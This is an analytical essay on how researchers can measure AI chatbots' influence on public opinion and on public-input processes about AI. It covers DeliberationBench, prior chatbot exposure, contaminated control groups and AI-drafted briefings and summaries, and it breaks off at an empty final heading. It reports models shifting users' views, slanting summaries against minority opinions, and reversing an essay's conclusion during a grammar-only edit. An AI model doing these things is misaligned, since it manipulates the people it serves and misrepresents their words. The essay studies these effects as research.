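In DeliberationBench, Kroner Dale and colleagues replace the AI-free baseline with a Deliberative Poll. They propose that an AI system should influence a user's views much as such a poll on the same topic would have. They reject the simpler goal of leaving views unchanged because a model rewarded for that might stop users from changing their minds even when they wanted to.

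Hewitt and colleagues think deliberation has several advantages as a standard. People who disagree about taxes may still agree on a fair way to discuss them, so nobody has to decide in advance which direction of change is good. Participants hear from opponents and competing experts, and so learn facts they would otherwise have missed. They change their minds mainly for reasons they accept, which respects their autonomy. Using this standard means assuming that these good influences account for most of the change in a poll.

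Passing the test only makes a chatbot's influence acceptable at first sight. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use faulty or one-sided arguments to move people in the same direction as deliberation would. It could also depart from deliberation for a good reason, such as supplying an important fact that the poll lacked. They therefore don't want developers to train models to maximize the match with deliberation, and they regard a zero or negative correlation as a reason for concern.

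Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can choose the briefing materials from a perfectly neutral position, that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that all the data are from the United States. *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a more basic objection, that small deliberating groups leave out the organized competition for power through which people work out their interests. By that standard, a trade union negotiating over AI at work may be a better example of public input than a weekend of deliberation among strangers.

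The statistical test also has a weakness, because a correlation ignores any amount added equally to every proposal. Suppose deliberation changes average support for three proposals by −0.4, 0 and +0.4 points, and a chatbot changes it by +0.6, +1.0 and +1.4. The correlation is perfect, although each of the chatbot's changes is a full point higher and the first is in the opposite direction. This weakness would matter less if a chatbot pushed people toward looser rules for AI. That influence would raise support for proposals that loosen the rules and lower it for those that tighten them, which would usually weaken the correlation.

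### New polls and old influence

DeliberationBench uses polls from 2019 to 2023, and old polls go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed, and they expect AI questions to need new polls soon. Kroner Dale and colleagues call for a continual supply of new polls. But participants in new polls will have had more contact with AI, so the benchmark may come to reflect the AI influence it is meant to judge.

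Part of the benchmark already predates ChatGPT. The 2019 and 2021 polls supply 21 of its proposals, on taxes, benefits, climate and energy. But all the proposals about chatbots come from a forum that Meta and Stanford's lab held in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 59.5% of the forum's US participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before deliberating, and 71.3% had done so by the survey afterwards. So none of the benchmark's material about AI is free of ChatGPT's influence.

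Prior use doesn't prove that chatbots shaped the participants' views. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users generally held similar views and moved in the same directions. Where they differed, non-users tended to be more cautious, and the gaps usually narrowed during deliberation. This is mildly reassuring, but people had chosen whether to use chatbots, and the non-users then spent a weekend talking with users. Similar views could mean that chatbots had little influence or that their influence had also reached non-users.

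Newer polls use AI as part of the procedure. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes a forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices that Meta organized with the lab in November 2025. An AI-assisted platform moderated discussions among 319 Americans, 56.5% of whom used a chatbot to learn about the briefing materials. The chatbot could answer only from those materials, which limited the information it could add but not which points it emphasized. Afterwards, 20% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. These answers record perceptions, and some participants may have been referring to the platform's prompts to consider other arguments.

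The public's starting opinions also change over time. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the US participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025. Deliberation raised the share by 4.6 points in 2023 and by 9.0 points in 2025. The topics differed, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but they illustrate how a benchmark based on changes in opinion depends on when people deliberate.

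#### The developer's interest

Some of the polls' sponsors have a stake in the answers. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation. They may have learned about real benefits, or the materials and setting may have favored AI. If a benchmark included that question, a chatbot that made people like AI more would appear to be influencing them well.

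The wearables forum provides some evidence against simple bias toward the sponsor. Meta sells AI glasses, but deliberation raised opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record from 54.7% to 72.7%, and lowered support for having no rules on their use in public from 35.8% to 24.3%. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, as academics and civil society groups did for the forum on AI agents that month. Outside vetting makes obvious slant less likely, but it helps less if the reviewers share the writers' assumptions. Hewitt and colleagues recommend being particularly concerned when a model departs from deliberation in a way that benefits its maker. That precaution depends on the poll not having shifted in the same direction.

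#### A shift that everyone shares

Suppose AI has raised average support for letting agents spend money from 4 to 6 on a 10-point scale, and balanced deliberation in a world without AI would have left it at 4. A developer then holds a new deliberative poll. If deliberation reverses the whole shift, support falls by 2 points, and the benchmark can flag a chatbot that leaves its users at 6. If deliberation reverses only a quarter of the shift, support falls by half a point, which a small poll could easily miss. If it reverses none of the shift, neither deliberation nor the chatbot changes average support, so the two appear to have the same influence.

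A rule about process can therefore detect a shared shift only to the extent that deliberation undoes it. Deliberation works by bringing disagreements into the open, so it is least likely to correct an assumption that the participants and experts all hold and that is built into the briefing materials.

Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that Kroner Dale and colleagues want developers to use DeliberationBench alongside tests of whether models lead people to true beliefs and represent diverse viewpoints. Even if everyone shares a false belief, researchers can check it against evidence that doesn't depend on public opinion. Values are harder to check, but organizers can invite people who reject the prevailing view and give them time to argue against it. If participants still favor letting agents spend money after hearing the strongest case against it, AI's role in forming their opinion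 isn't enough reason to dismiss it. But this approach fails when nobody has thought to question an assumption, because organizers then have no critics to invite.

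## How much AI the control group already uses

Whether AI has created assumptions that nobody thinks to question depends partly on how many people use it. If most people in a control group had never used a chatbot, they would be close to the AI-free group that critics of randomized access want, at least in their own use of AI. But if most participants use one every day, the experiment adds only a few minutes to the many hours they have already spent with chatbots.

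### Users and non-users in late 2026

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Some people use both, so these worldwide totals overlap, and neither measures the share of a country's adults who use AI.

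National surveys are more useful for estimating how many people in a control group already use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The share using ChatGPT was 44%, up from 34% a year earlier. If a control group represented the US public, about half its members would already use chatbots.

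Far fewer people use chatbots for news or politics. In the same survey, 13% used them for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across the countries it covered used them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Estimates depend on how the question is worded. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 61% of US adults said they never get news from chatbots, 20% said rarely, and 19% said sometimes or often.

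*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in October. Of those users, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

These numbers support the view that chatbots have had little direct influence on elections, but they are less relevant to public input on how AI systems should behave. Someone who has asked a chatbot only for recipes, and never about the midterms, still knows how it refuses requests, flatters its users and remembers earlier conversations. If a developer asks that person whether chatbots should do those things, they are judging a familiar product. For public input on AI, the 49% who use chatbots at all are therefore a better measure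 of prior contact than the 8% who ask about elections. Neither figure shows how many people have asked a chatbot what rules AI should follow.

#### Who remains unexposed

Non-users are mostly older and often poorer. Gottfried and colleagues found that 77% of adults aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. The share is 59% among lower-income people and 34% among upper-income people. About seven in ten non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year, and six in ten give lack of interest as a major reason, so this group will probably not disappear soon.

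But people who avoid chatbots may still encounter AI elsewhere. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. So at most 40% of adults avoided both chatbots and summaries, and the true share is probably lower because some people who don't read the summaries use chatbots. Even people who avoid both may read news or take professional advice that AI helped to produce.

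Researchers could run an experiment only on people who have never used a chatbot. That would measure the effect of first contact, which a trial among regular users can't measure. However, the participants would be mainly older people with little interest in the technology, and the result might not apply to a 25-year-old who eagerly started using chatbots in 2023. The participants would also still share any AI influence that had reached them through other people.

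### The thirty-first hour

Political scientists studied prior exposure long before chatbots. When researchers test a political message in a survey, some participants have already heard it on the news, so for them the experiment estimates the effect of hearing it again. Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk raised this problem in 2007, and Druckman and Leeper studied it in 2012, calling it pretreatment.

Hearing it again may do much less than hearing it the first time. Suppose that talking to a chatbot moves a person's answer on a 100-point scale according to

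shift = 10(1 − e^(−h/10))

where h is the total number of hours they have spent with it. The shift approaches 10 points but never reaches it, and each hour adds less than the one before:

| Hours already spent | Shift so far | Effect of one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day accumulates 30 hours of use in about six months. If researchers recruit people like this and give half of them another hour, both groups have already shifted by 9.5 points at the start, and the difference between them at the end is 0.05 points.

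No realistic experiment would detect that difference. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers need about 6 million people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the thirty-first hour, compared with about 16,000 for the first. They would almost certainly report no significant effect. This would be correct about the additional hour, which makes hardly any difference, but would miss the 9.5 points by which the chatbot had already moved everyone.

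Participants in a real sample differ in how much they have already used AI. If half have never used a chatbot and half have used one for 30 hours, the experiment finds an average effect of 0.5 points, while the average shift before it began was 4.75. Reporting the groups separately would show effects of 0.95 for non-users and 0.05 for users. This would strongly suggest that the influence levels off, but not prove it, because the groups may respond differently for other reasons, such as age.

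It is uncertain whether real influence follows such a curve. Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with the technology changed their chatbots' effect, which is evidence against leveling off. If every hour had the same effect, researchers would find 0.95 points among regular users too, and could multiply that by the hours of past use to estimate the total. The effect can't stay constant indefinitely on a scale that ends at 100, but it might over the range that matters.

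The large effects in persuasion experiments don't settle the question either. A chatbot told to argue for a higher minimum wage gives most people arguments they have not heard from a chatbot before, so even frequent AI users have had little exposure to this kind of influence. But they could already have had so much exposure to the attitudes that chatbots convey in ordinary use, such as an easy acceptance of AI advice, that more would have little further effect. Researchers would have to test that influence separately, and its effect is the one most likely to look like zero among regular users.

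The direction of any earlier influence isn't obvious. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 35% of those 65 and over). Using chatbots may have made young people wary, or they may have been wary for other reasons, such as worry about jobs, and used chatbots anyway.

### When the control arm uses AI too

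Prior exposure to AI would be a problem even if the control group stopped using it when the experiment began, and participants may not stop. Someone without access to the researchers' chatbot can use another one, and some people in the treatment group never use the access they have.

Suppose 90% of the treatment group and 60% of the control group use AI during a study, and using it raises a person's answer by 4 points. AI use then raises the treatment group's average by 3.6 points and the control group's by 2.4. The difference between the groups is 1.2 points, which is 30% of the 4-point effect of using AI.

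The standard statistical correction is to divide the difference in answers by the difference in use. Here, 1.2 divided by 0.3 gives back the 4 points. If nobody gives up AI because they received access to it, then 60% of participants would use AI in either arm, 10% would use it in neither, and 30% would use it only if they got access. Assignment changes nothing for the first two groups, so the whole difference comes from the third, whom statisticians call compliers, and the corrected figure is the average effect on them.

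This limitation matters only if the effect varies from person to person. People who would use AI whatever the researchers did are probably its keenest users, and AI could influence them more or less than other people. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers never observe them without AI.

The correction also makes the result less precise. Dividing by 0.3 turns a margin of error of 1.2 points into one of 4, and researchers need about 11 times as many participants to return to 1.2. If use in the control arm rose to 85%, compliers would be only 5% of participants, and the same precision would require 400 times as many people as an experiment in which everyone followed their assignment.

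Another assumption is that access matters only by turning non-users into users. This assumption fails if people who would have used AI anyway use more of it, or a better version, in the treatment arm. Rijo notes that since October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts have offered only the Flash-Lite model, not Flash or Pro. A control participant with a free account and a treatment participant with the strongest available model would both count as users. If the stronger model had more influence, dividing by the difference in use would exaggerate the effect of use.

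Even a perfect correction leaves out the common exposure, because subtracting one arm's average from the other's has already removed it.

#### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Researchers can instead try to prevent the control group from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use by control groups among the main threats to such trials, along with influence between members of the same team or class. It recommends that researchers monitor who uses AI, take steps to prevent contamination, and assign whole groups to the same arm where members might influence each other. It also recommends asking participants about their AI experience beforehand and keeping the model version fixed during the study.

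This advice is sensible for AI use during a study, but it helps less with earlier use. Researchers who ask about experience can report results separately for newcomers and regular users, but they can't undo the regular users' earlier exposure. The guidelines are for trials that measure how well people perform with AI, not what they think, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Their recommendation that every claim state what AI access was compared with also suits public-input experiments, where an honest description would be "compared with people who could use their own chatbots as usual".

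Keeping people away from AI for long may also become difficult. The clearest evidence comes from a study begun in August 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). METR paid experienced software developers to do their usual work. The developers submitted each task before starting it, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. An earlier study with the same basic design had found that AI made tasks take 19% longer.

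The new study was hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of the participants who answered METR's questions, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. The results suggested that AI now reduced the time tasks took by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both margins of error included no effect. METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger, since the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most.

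METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers, but it attributes most of the change to rising expectations of AI.

The study measured productivity, not opinion, and its 57 developers depend on these tools for work far more than most people do. The withheld tasks have no close counterpart in a public-input experiment, where everyone answers the same questions. Participants would also find it much easier to go without AI during a twenty-minute survey than during months of paid work. The refusals to take part are more relevant. If an experiment required people to give up AI for several weeks before a forum, the heaviest users would be the least likely to sign up, and the control group would care less about AI than the real public does. METR could work out the likely direction of its error, but for opinions about AI rules, nobody knows whether losing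 the heaviest users would make the estimated effect too large or too small.

### AI that people don't choose to use

A person who agrees to avoid chatbots may still encounter AI without asking for it when they search the web, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above or among their ordinary results. According to the Social Science Research Council, 54% of people in a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of six countries had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, including 61% in the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that only 34% used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT in a typical week.

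Google's AI Mode, which answers searches as a chatbot would, had more than 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. The Reuters Institute observed that Google turns off its ordinary AI summaries for some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions. Someone preparing for a forum on AI agents would mostly search for background.

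For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 participants mock pages of search results about one of four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The researchers then compared participants' attitudes, intended behavior and support for related policies.

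Compared with the control group, people who saw a summary about benefits were 0.38 points more favorable on the researchers' scale, and those who saw one about harms were 0.40 points less favorable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a few lines of text. On a 100-point question with a standard deviation of 30, that would be about 8 points.

The effect on policy views was less even. Summaries about harms lowered policy support by 0.34 points, while those about benefits raised it by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries moved policy support toward the stance each summary took, but that result comes mainly from the summaries about harms. Intended behavior showed a similar pattern. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.097 for policy support), so the experiment doesn't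 establish that warnings work better. But it gives little evidence that a favorable summary changes which policies people want, which is what public-input processes ask about.

Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. This suggests moving summaries down the page would not remove most of their influence.

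These summaries were also deliberately one-sided. A search engine that listed benefits and harms together would probably shift people's answers less, and in no consistent direction. But the experiment does show that AI can affect people's answers even when they don't seek it out or converse with it. A control group that avoids chatbots but uses a search engine normally therefore still receives some AI treatment.

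In the experiment, summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if influence levels off with exposure, but summaries about harms showed no such pattern. This is only indirect support for the curve, because familiarity with an issue is not the same as past contact with AI.

Summaries about benefits also had more effect on the attitudes of people who trusted AI more, and summaries about harms had more effect on those people's policy support. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. If these patterns hold generally, the people most exposed to AI are also the most affected by it. Multiplying average exposure by average effect would then underestimate AI's total influence. For example, suppose half the public uses AI, and it moves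 users by 6 points but would move non-users by only 2. The actual average shift is 3 points, but multiplying one half by the average effect of 4 points gives 2.

### Answers that a chatbot wrote

AI can also affect the results without changing anyone's mind, by supplying the answers. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys, in which a model answers in place of people, among the difficulties pollsters faced this year, but maintains that polls have not gotten worse. A public-input process can exclude synthetic surveys by design, but an online one may still attract fake accounts or real participants who let a chatbot answer for them.

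Suppose the true averages in an experiment are 62 in the treatment arm and 60 in the control arm. If 10% of participants in each arm paste in a chatbot's answer, which is always 80, the averages become 63.8 and 62. The measured effect falls only from 2 points to 1.8, but the control arm appears 2 points more favorable than its members are.

The error is worse if the arms copy at different rates. People in the treatment arm already have a chatbot open, so they may be more likely to copy from it. If 20% of them do, against 10% of the control arm, the treatment average rises to 65.6 and the measured effect to 3.6 points. Nearly half of that effect would come from participants who copied the chatbot's opinion and might not share it.

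Researchers can reduce this problem by interviewing people in person or having them answer in a supervised room. Either setting keeps both groups from using chatbots and search summaries during the session, though not in the months before it.

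## Influence through experts, media and organizers

Participants in a supervised room cannot use chatbots, but other people still choose the questions, write the briefing pack and invite experts. If those people use AI, it can influence participants in both arms of an experiment.

### One consultation from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks 600 members of the public whether its AI agents should be allowed to buy things for users without checking first. They meet in small groups, and only half the groups can consult a chatbot.

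The organizers first choose the questions. A staff member might ask a chatbot for 20 questions and keep the eight clearest. If the chatbot proposes several questions about spending limits and none about whether agents should spend money at all, both arms of the experiment will debate limits.

An editor then compiles a briefing pack with arguments for and against. Even an editor who writes every word may research the subject with a chatbot, and chatbots often cite AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that 42.7% of the sources ChatGPT cited in June 2026 appeared to be AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. The June share ranged from 27.5% to 45.8% across prompt types.

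At the forum, an expert on payment fraud gives a statement she prepared with a chatbot. Some of what she knows about agents comes from papers other scientists wrote or reviewed with AI. Between sessions, participants read news articles that AI may have helped to write. An AI facilitator prompts quiet members to speak and suggests wording that a group can agree on. Afterwards, another tool sorts the comments into themes, and a model drafts the summary that the developer's executives read.

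The researchers randomize only which groups can open the chatbot. Every group gets the same questions, pack, experts and facilitator, so AI's influence through these remains even in groups without the chatbot. The summary comes after participants have answered, so it can change what the executives learn without changing anyone's answer. Comparing the two arms' answers would therefore not reveal its effect.

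### A briefing that moves both arms by 5 points

Suppose participants rate, from 0 to 100, their support for letting AI agents make small purchases without approval. After reading a briefing written by people, they would average 50. The organizers instead use a briefing drafted by a model, which describes the convenience of agents in detail and the risks in general terms. This raises the average to 55 in both arms of the experiment.

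The treatment arm also has a chatbot, but it only repeats points from the pack, so that arm stays at 55. The researchers correctly report that the chatbot made no difference, but AI still moved everyone by 5 points.

The briefing may even be why the researchers found no effect. If people had written it, the chatbot's arguments would have been new to participants and might have raised the treatment arm to 53, in which case the researchers would have reported an effect of 3 points.

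### How much of the material AI writes

Researchers estimate AI's share of published text with detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Several audits use Pangram, a commercial detector. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested version 4.1 on 9,687 English texts by people, and it labeled none of them as AI. So the true rate of such errors for similar texts is probably below about 0.03%. Pangram also caught 96.7% of the texts that AI had written entirely. One of the study's researchers works for Pangram's maker.

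#### News and opinion pages

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of Pangram to check about 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labeled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. Pangram employees also helped write this study, but its check on false positives is reassuring, since Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles (0.10%) from before December 2022.

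The overall figure is a poor guide to what participants in a consultation would read. Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 had a rate of 1.7%, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports, which are unlikely to change anyone's view of AI agents, had the highest rate, but the rate for science and technology was also well above average, at about 16%.

Opinion pages are more likely to persuade. At the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces that summer and 0.71% of other articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, and organizers often invite such people to testify.

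A year later, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar check of 310 guest columns in the same papers. Pangram labeled ten columns as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, together 16% of those checked. The increase since 2025 is hard to judge because the earlier figure also covers staff columnists, who hardly used AI.

#### Science and official writing

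Peer reviewers help decide which findings experts can cite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. The conference had prohibited AI-generated reviews. The paper also cites research suggesting that AI helps individual scientists publish more while narrowing the range of topics studied. If so, experts may know more about some questions and less about others because of AI, even if they never use it.

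The closest figures for official and corporate writing come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that in August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 5.8% of pages on .gov sites, 6.1% on .edu, 14.6% on .org and 29.5% on .com. The study used two AI detectors. It corrected for human writing they wrongly flagged, using pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, and for AI writing they missed, using texts of known origin.

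These percentages include old pages, so AI's share of newly written pages is probably higher. The .com figure is only a rough guide to corporate statements because it covers small businesses as well as large companies.

#### Words and ideas

A detector that examines wording can't show who came up with an argument. Pangram labeled a *Washington Post* column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as entirely AI-written. Schnell told Albergotti that the thinking was original and that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar. If an expert instead took arguments from a chatbot and put them in her own words, Pangram would probably label the result as human.

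Desai and colleagues tested whether models could detect AI ideas in 50 stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI's in 98% of the stories. Researchers may therefore be able to audit testimony for AI arguments as well as AI prose, although a method that works on fiction may work less well on policy testimony.

### Whether AI changes the argument

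The use of AI by editors and experts matters much more if it changes what people conclude than if it only polishes sentences. Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether it changes conclusions.

In one experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to a language model. About half of those with access relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. People who used the model lightly, for example to find information, wrote essays much like those of people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

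A separate test avoids this problem by starting from the same drafts. Eighty-six students wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues later had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the original drafts using the same comments. They then used software to represent each text's meaning as a point, with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

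Some conclusions changed even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

The researchers interpret the shared direction as support for self-driving cars. A similar tendency in a briefing about AI agents could make participants more willing to trust those agents. However, the evidence that the edits favored self-driving cars consists of examples rather than a count of essays that changed sides. Word counts are also ambiguous, because the models' general revisions increased both positive language (by 37% to 54%) and negative language (by 24% to 38%). The experiment is better evidence that AI editing changes meaning than that it favors technology.

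The peer reviews suggest that AI can also change which standards experts apply. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of about 9,000 papers. Each paper had one of each, so differences between papers can't explain the results. The AI reviews were 32% less likely to name clarity as a strength and 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. Their average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, a gap of 0.3 points rather than the full point reported in the abstract. Reviewers who used AI to write their reviews may have had different priorities anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused all of the change.

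An expert who used AI this way might tell participants in both arms to judge agents by whether they work reliably at scale, and say less about whether users can understand them.

### The organizers' own tools

Organizers also use AI to process what participants say. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts a statement from group members' written opinions and revises it after they criticize the draft. Other tools sort and summarize comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven US federal agencies use AI to help analyze public comments on proposed regulations.

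AI summaries may underrepresent unpopular opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarize 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI is changing life. Every model did a worse job of representing people who considered their own view a minority one. But any short summary has to leave something out, and a human summarizer might also favor common views, so organizers need to know whether AI does worse than the person it replaces.

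A modest difference in how often a tool picks up each side's comments could mislead a developer. If 700 comments support a proposal and 300 oppose it, and the tool picks up 90% of the supporting comments but only 60% of the opposing ones, its summary will reflect 630 and 180. Opposition will appear to be 22% instead of 30%.

An AI summary may leave out a point for reasons that have little to do with its merits. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) explains that models don't give equal attention to every part of a long text, so a summary could omit a speaker because of when they spoke. It also cites a study in which older, smaller models favored left-of-center opinions when summarizing social media posts. That is weak evidence about the tools organizers use now, but it shows that a summary can be politically slanted.

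Public comments can change agency rules. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies had directly adopted wording from about 11% of the comments matched to provisions the agencies later modified, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they added. If a tool overlooks a comment, the commenter could therefore lose a chance to change the rule.

#### Whose side models take

Spangher and colleagues also had five models comment on proposals from 558 US rulemakings and compared their comments with real ones. When a model and a person addressed the same point, a second model judged whether they agreed. With ordinary instructions, all five models agreed most with government bodies or industry, and four agreed least with labor unions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, for example, agreed with 65% of the government claims and 48% of the union claims. Human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, but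 the models did so more.

Outright opposition to a proposal made up 5.1% of the models' claims, compared with 30.4% of people's. Arguments from experience made up 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's claims, compared with 5.8% of people's.

The researchers tested comments that models wrote, so their results don't show that agencies' summaries favor industry. The results are more relevant to briefing packs. If an organizer used one of these models to list objections to AI agents, the list would probably contain many suggested adjustments and few reasons to reject agents altogether. Participants might then see a spending limit as the cautious option, even though some would have preferred a ban.

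### Whether editors and rival models cancel the influence

Defenders of randomized access can reply that professionals review what AI gives them before passing it on. Editors check drafts, experts know their subjects, and advisory committees vet briefing packs for major consultations. Low rates of AI text at large newspapers suggest that some institutions limit its use. The essay experiment also suggests that people who ask a model for information but do their own writing can keep their own positions.

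Many newspaper editors, however, have evidently missed errors in AI-generated articles that they could have checked. Russell and colleagues examined 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human. They found hallucinated claims, such as invented quotations or wrong statistics, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. A slant is harder to spot than a false quotation. But AI articles are more common at small papers, which may have fewer editors, so these results probably understate what a well-funded advisory committee would catch.

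The conference reviewers had strong reasons to be careful, because senior colleagues could see their names and the rules forbade them from generating reviews with AI. The AI reviews still applied different criteria. Checking a briefing pack for accuracy also doesn't reveal omissions, such as the option of a ban.

Another reply is that intermediaries use competing models, whose influences offset one another, but models that write differently can still favor the same policy. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which shows that the models differ in style but not whether they favor different policies.

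Different models' influences can offset each other only if the models lean in opposite directions, as Gemma and Grok did on abortion, but that may be the exception. The three companies' models moved the student essays in a similar direction, and the five models that commented on regulations, from OpenAI and Meta, had much the same allies. In DeliberationBench, conversations with six models also had similar effects on people's views. Careful human checking therefore looks like a better safeguard than a mixture of models.

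### Randomizing the materials

Researchers can measure influence through a briefing by randomizing the briefing itself. They would give some groups a pack that people had written and others a pack that a model had drafted, and separately randomize who gets a chatbot. In the earlier example, the four kinds of group would average:

| Briefing pack | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 50 | 53 |
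| Drafted by a model | 55 | 55 |

A trial that gives everyone the model's pack and randomizes only the chatbot produces the bottom row and finds no effect. Comparing the rows shows that the model's pack raised support by 5 points among people without a chatbot. The top row shows that the chatbot would have had an effect if people had written the pack.

The researchers need more than one pack of each kind, however many participants they have, because even two human writers would produce packs that moved readers by different amounts. If the effects of packs of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two packs has a standard deviation of about 5.7, which is larger than the effect the researchers are looking for. With 20 packs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 1.3. The researchers should also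 let editors and advisory committees revise the AI drafts as they normally would. Otherwise they would measure the effect of raw drafts that no careful organizer would use.

Experts are harder to randomize because they differ in knowledge and charm. Researchers could ask each expert to record answers to several questions, using AI to prepare for a randomly chosen half. They would then show the AI-prepared answers to some groups and the unaided answers to others. This would measure the effect of using AI to prepare, but not the effect of years of AI-assisted reading on the expert's beliefs.

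Summarizing tools are easier to test because AI and a human team can summarize the same transcripts. Researchers could randomly give decision-makers one of the two summaries and compare their decisions. They could also ask participants how well each summary represents them. To test facilitation, researchers have to vary it during the discussion. The experiment with Finnish students does this by randomizing whether groups use AI to bring viewpoints together.

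Even these designs don't create an AI-free consultation. The people who write the human pack have read the news, searched the web and perhaps talked to colleagues who use chatbots. Suppose these influences have already raised the average among readers of the human pack from 48 to 50, and readers of the model's pack average 55. The experiment will measure a 5-point effect of AI drafting, although AI has moved readers of the model's pack by 7 points. Participants in every group also bring what they absorbed from the media beforehand.

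AI's influence on the choice of questions is also hard to measure. Researchers can let AI suggest the agenda for some groups and people suggest it for others, but the groups may then answer different questions, leaving no common scale for comparison. Asking every group a few identical questions at the end would help, but AI could also influence whoever chooses those questions. Organizers could avoid some AI influence by using only sources published before ChatGPT's release, but those sources would contain little about the AI agents participants are supposed to judge.

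## Whether small effects fade or add up

A participant in a public-input experiment may spend twenty minutes with a chatbot, while many people outside it have used one for years. If each week's influence lasts long enough for the next week's to build on it, an effect too small to matter in one forum could still have changed opinion a great deal, but years of use may add very little if the influence wears off within days. A short experiment usually doesn't measure how much of the influence lasts.

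### The arithmetic of accumulation

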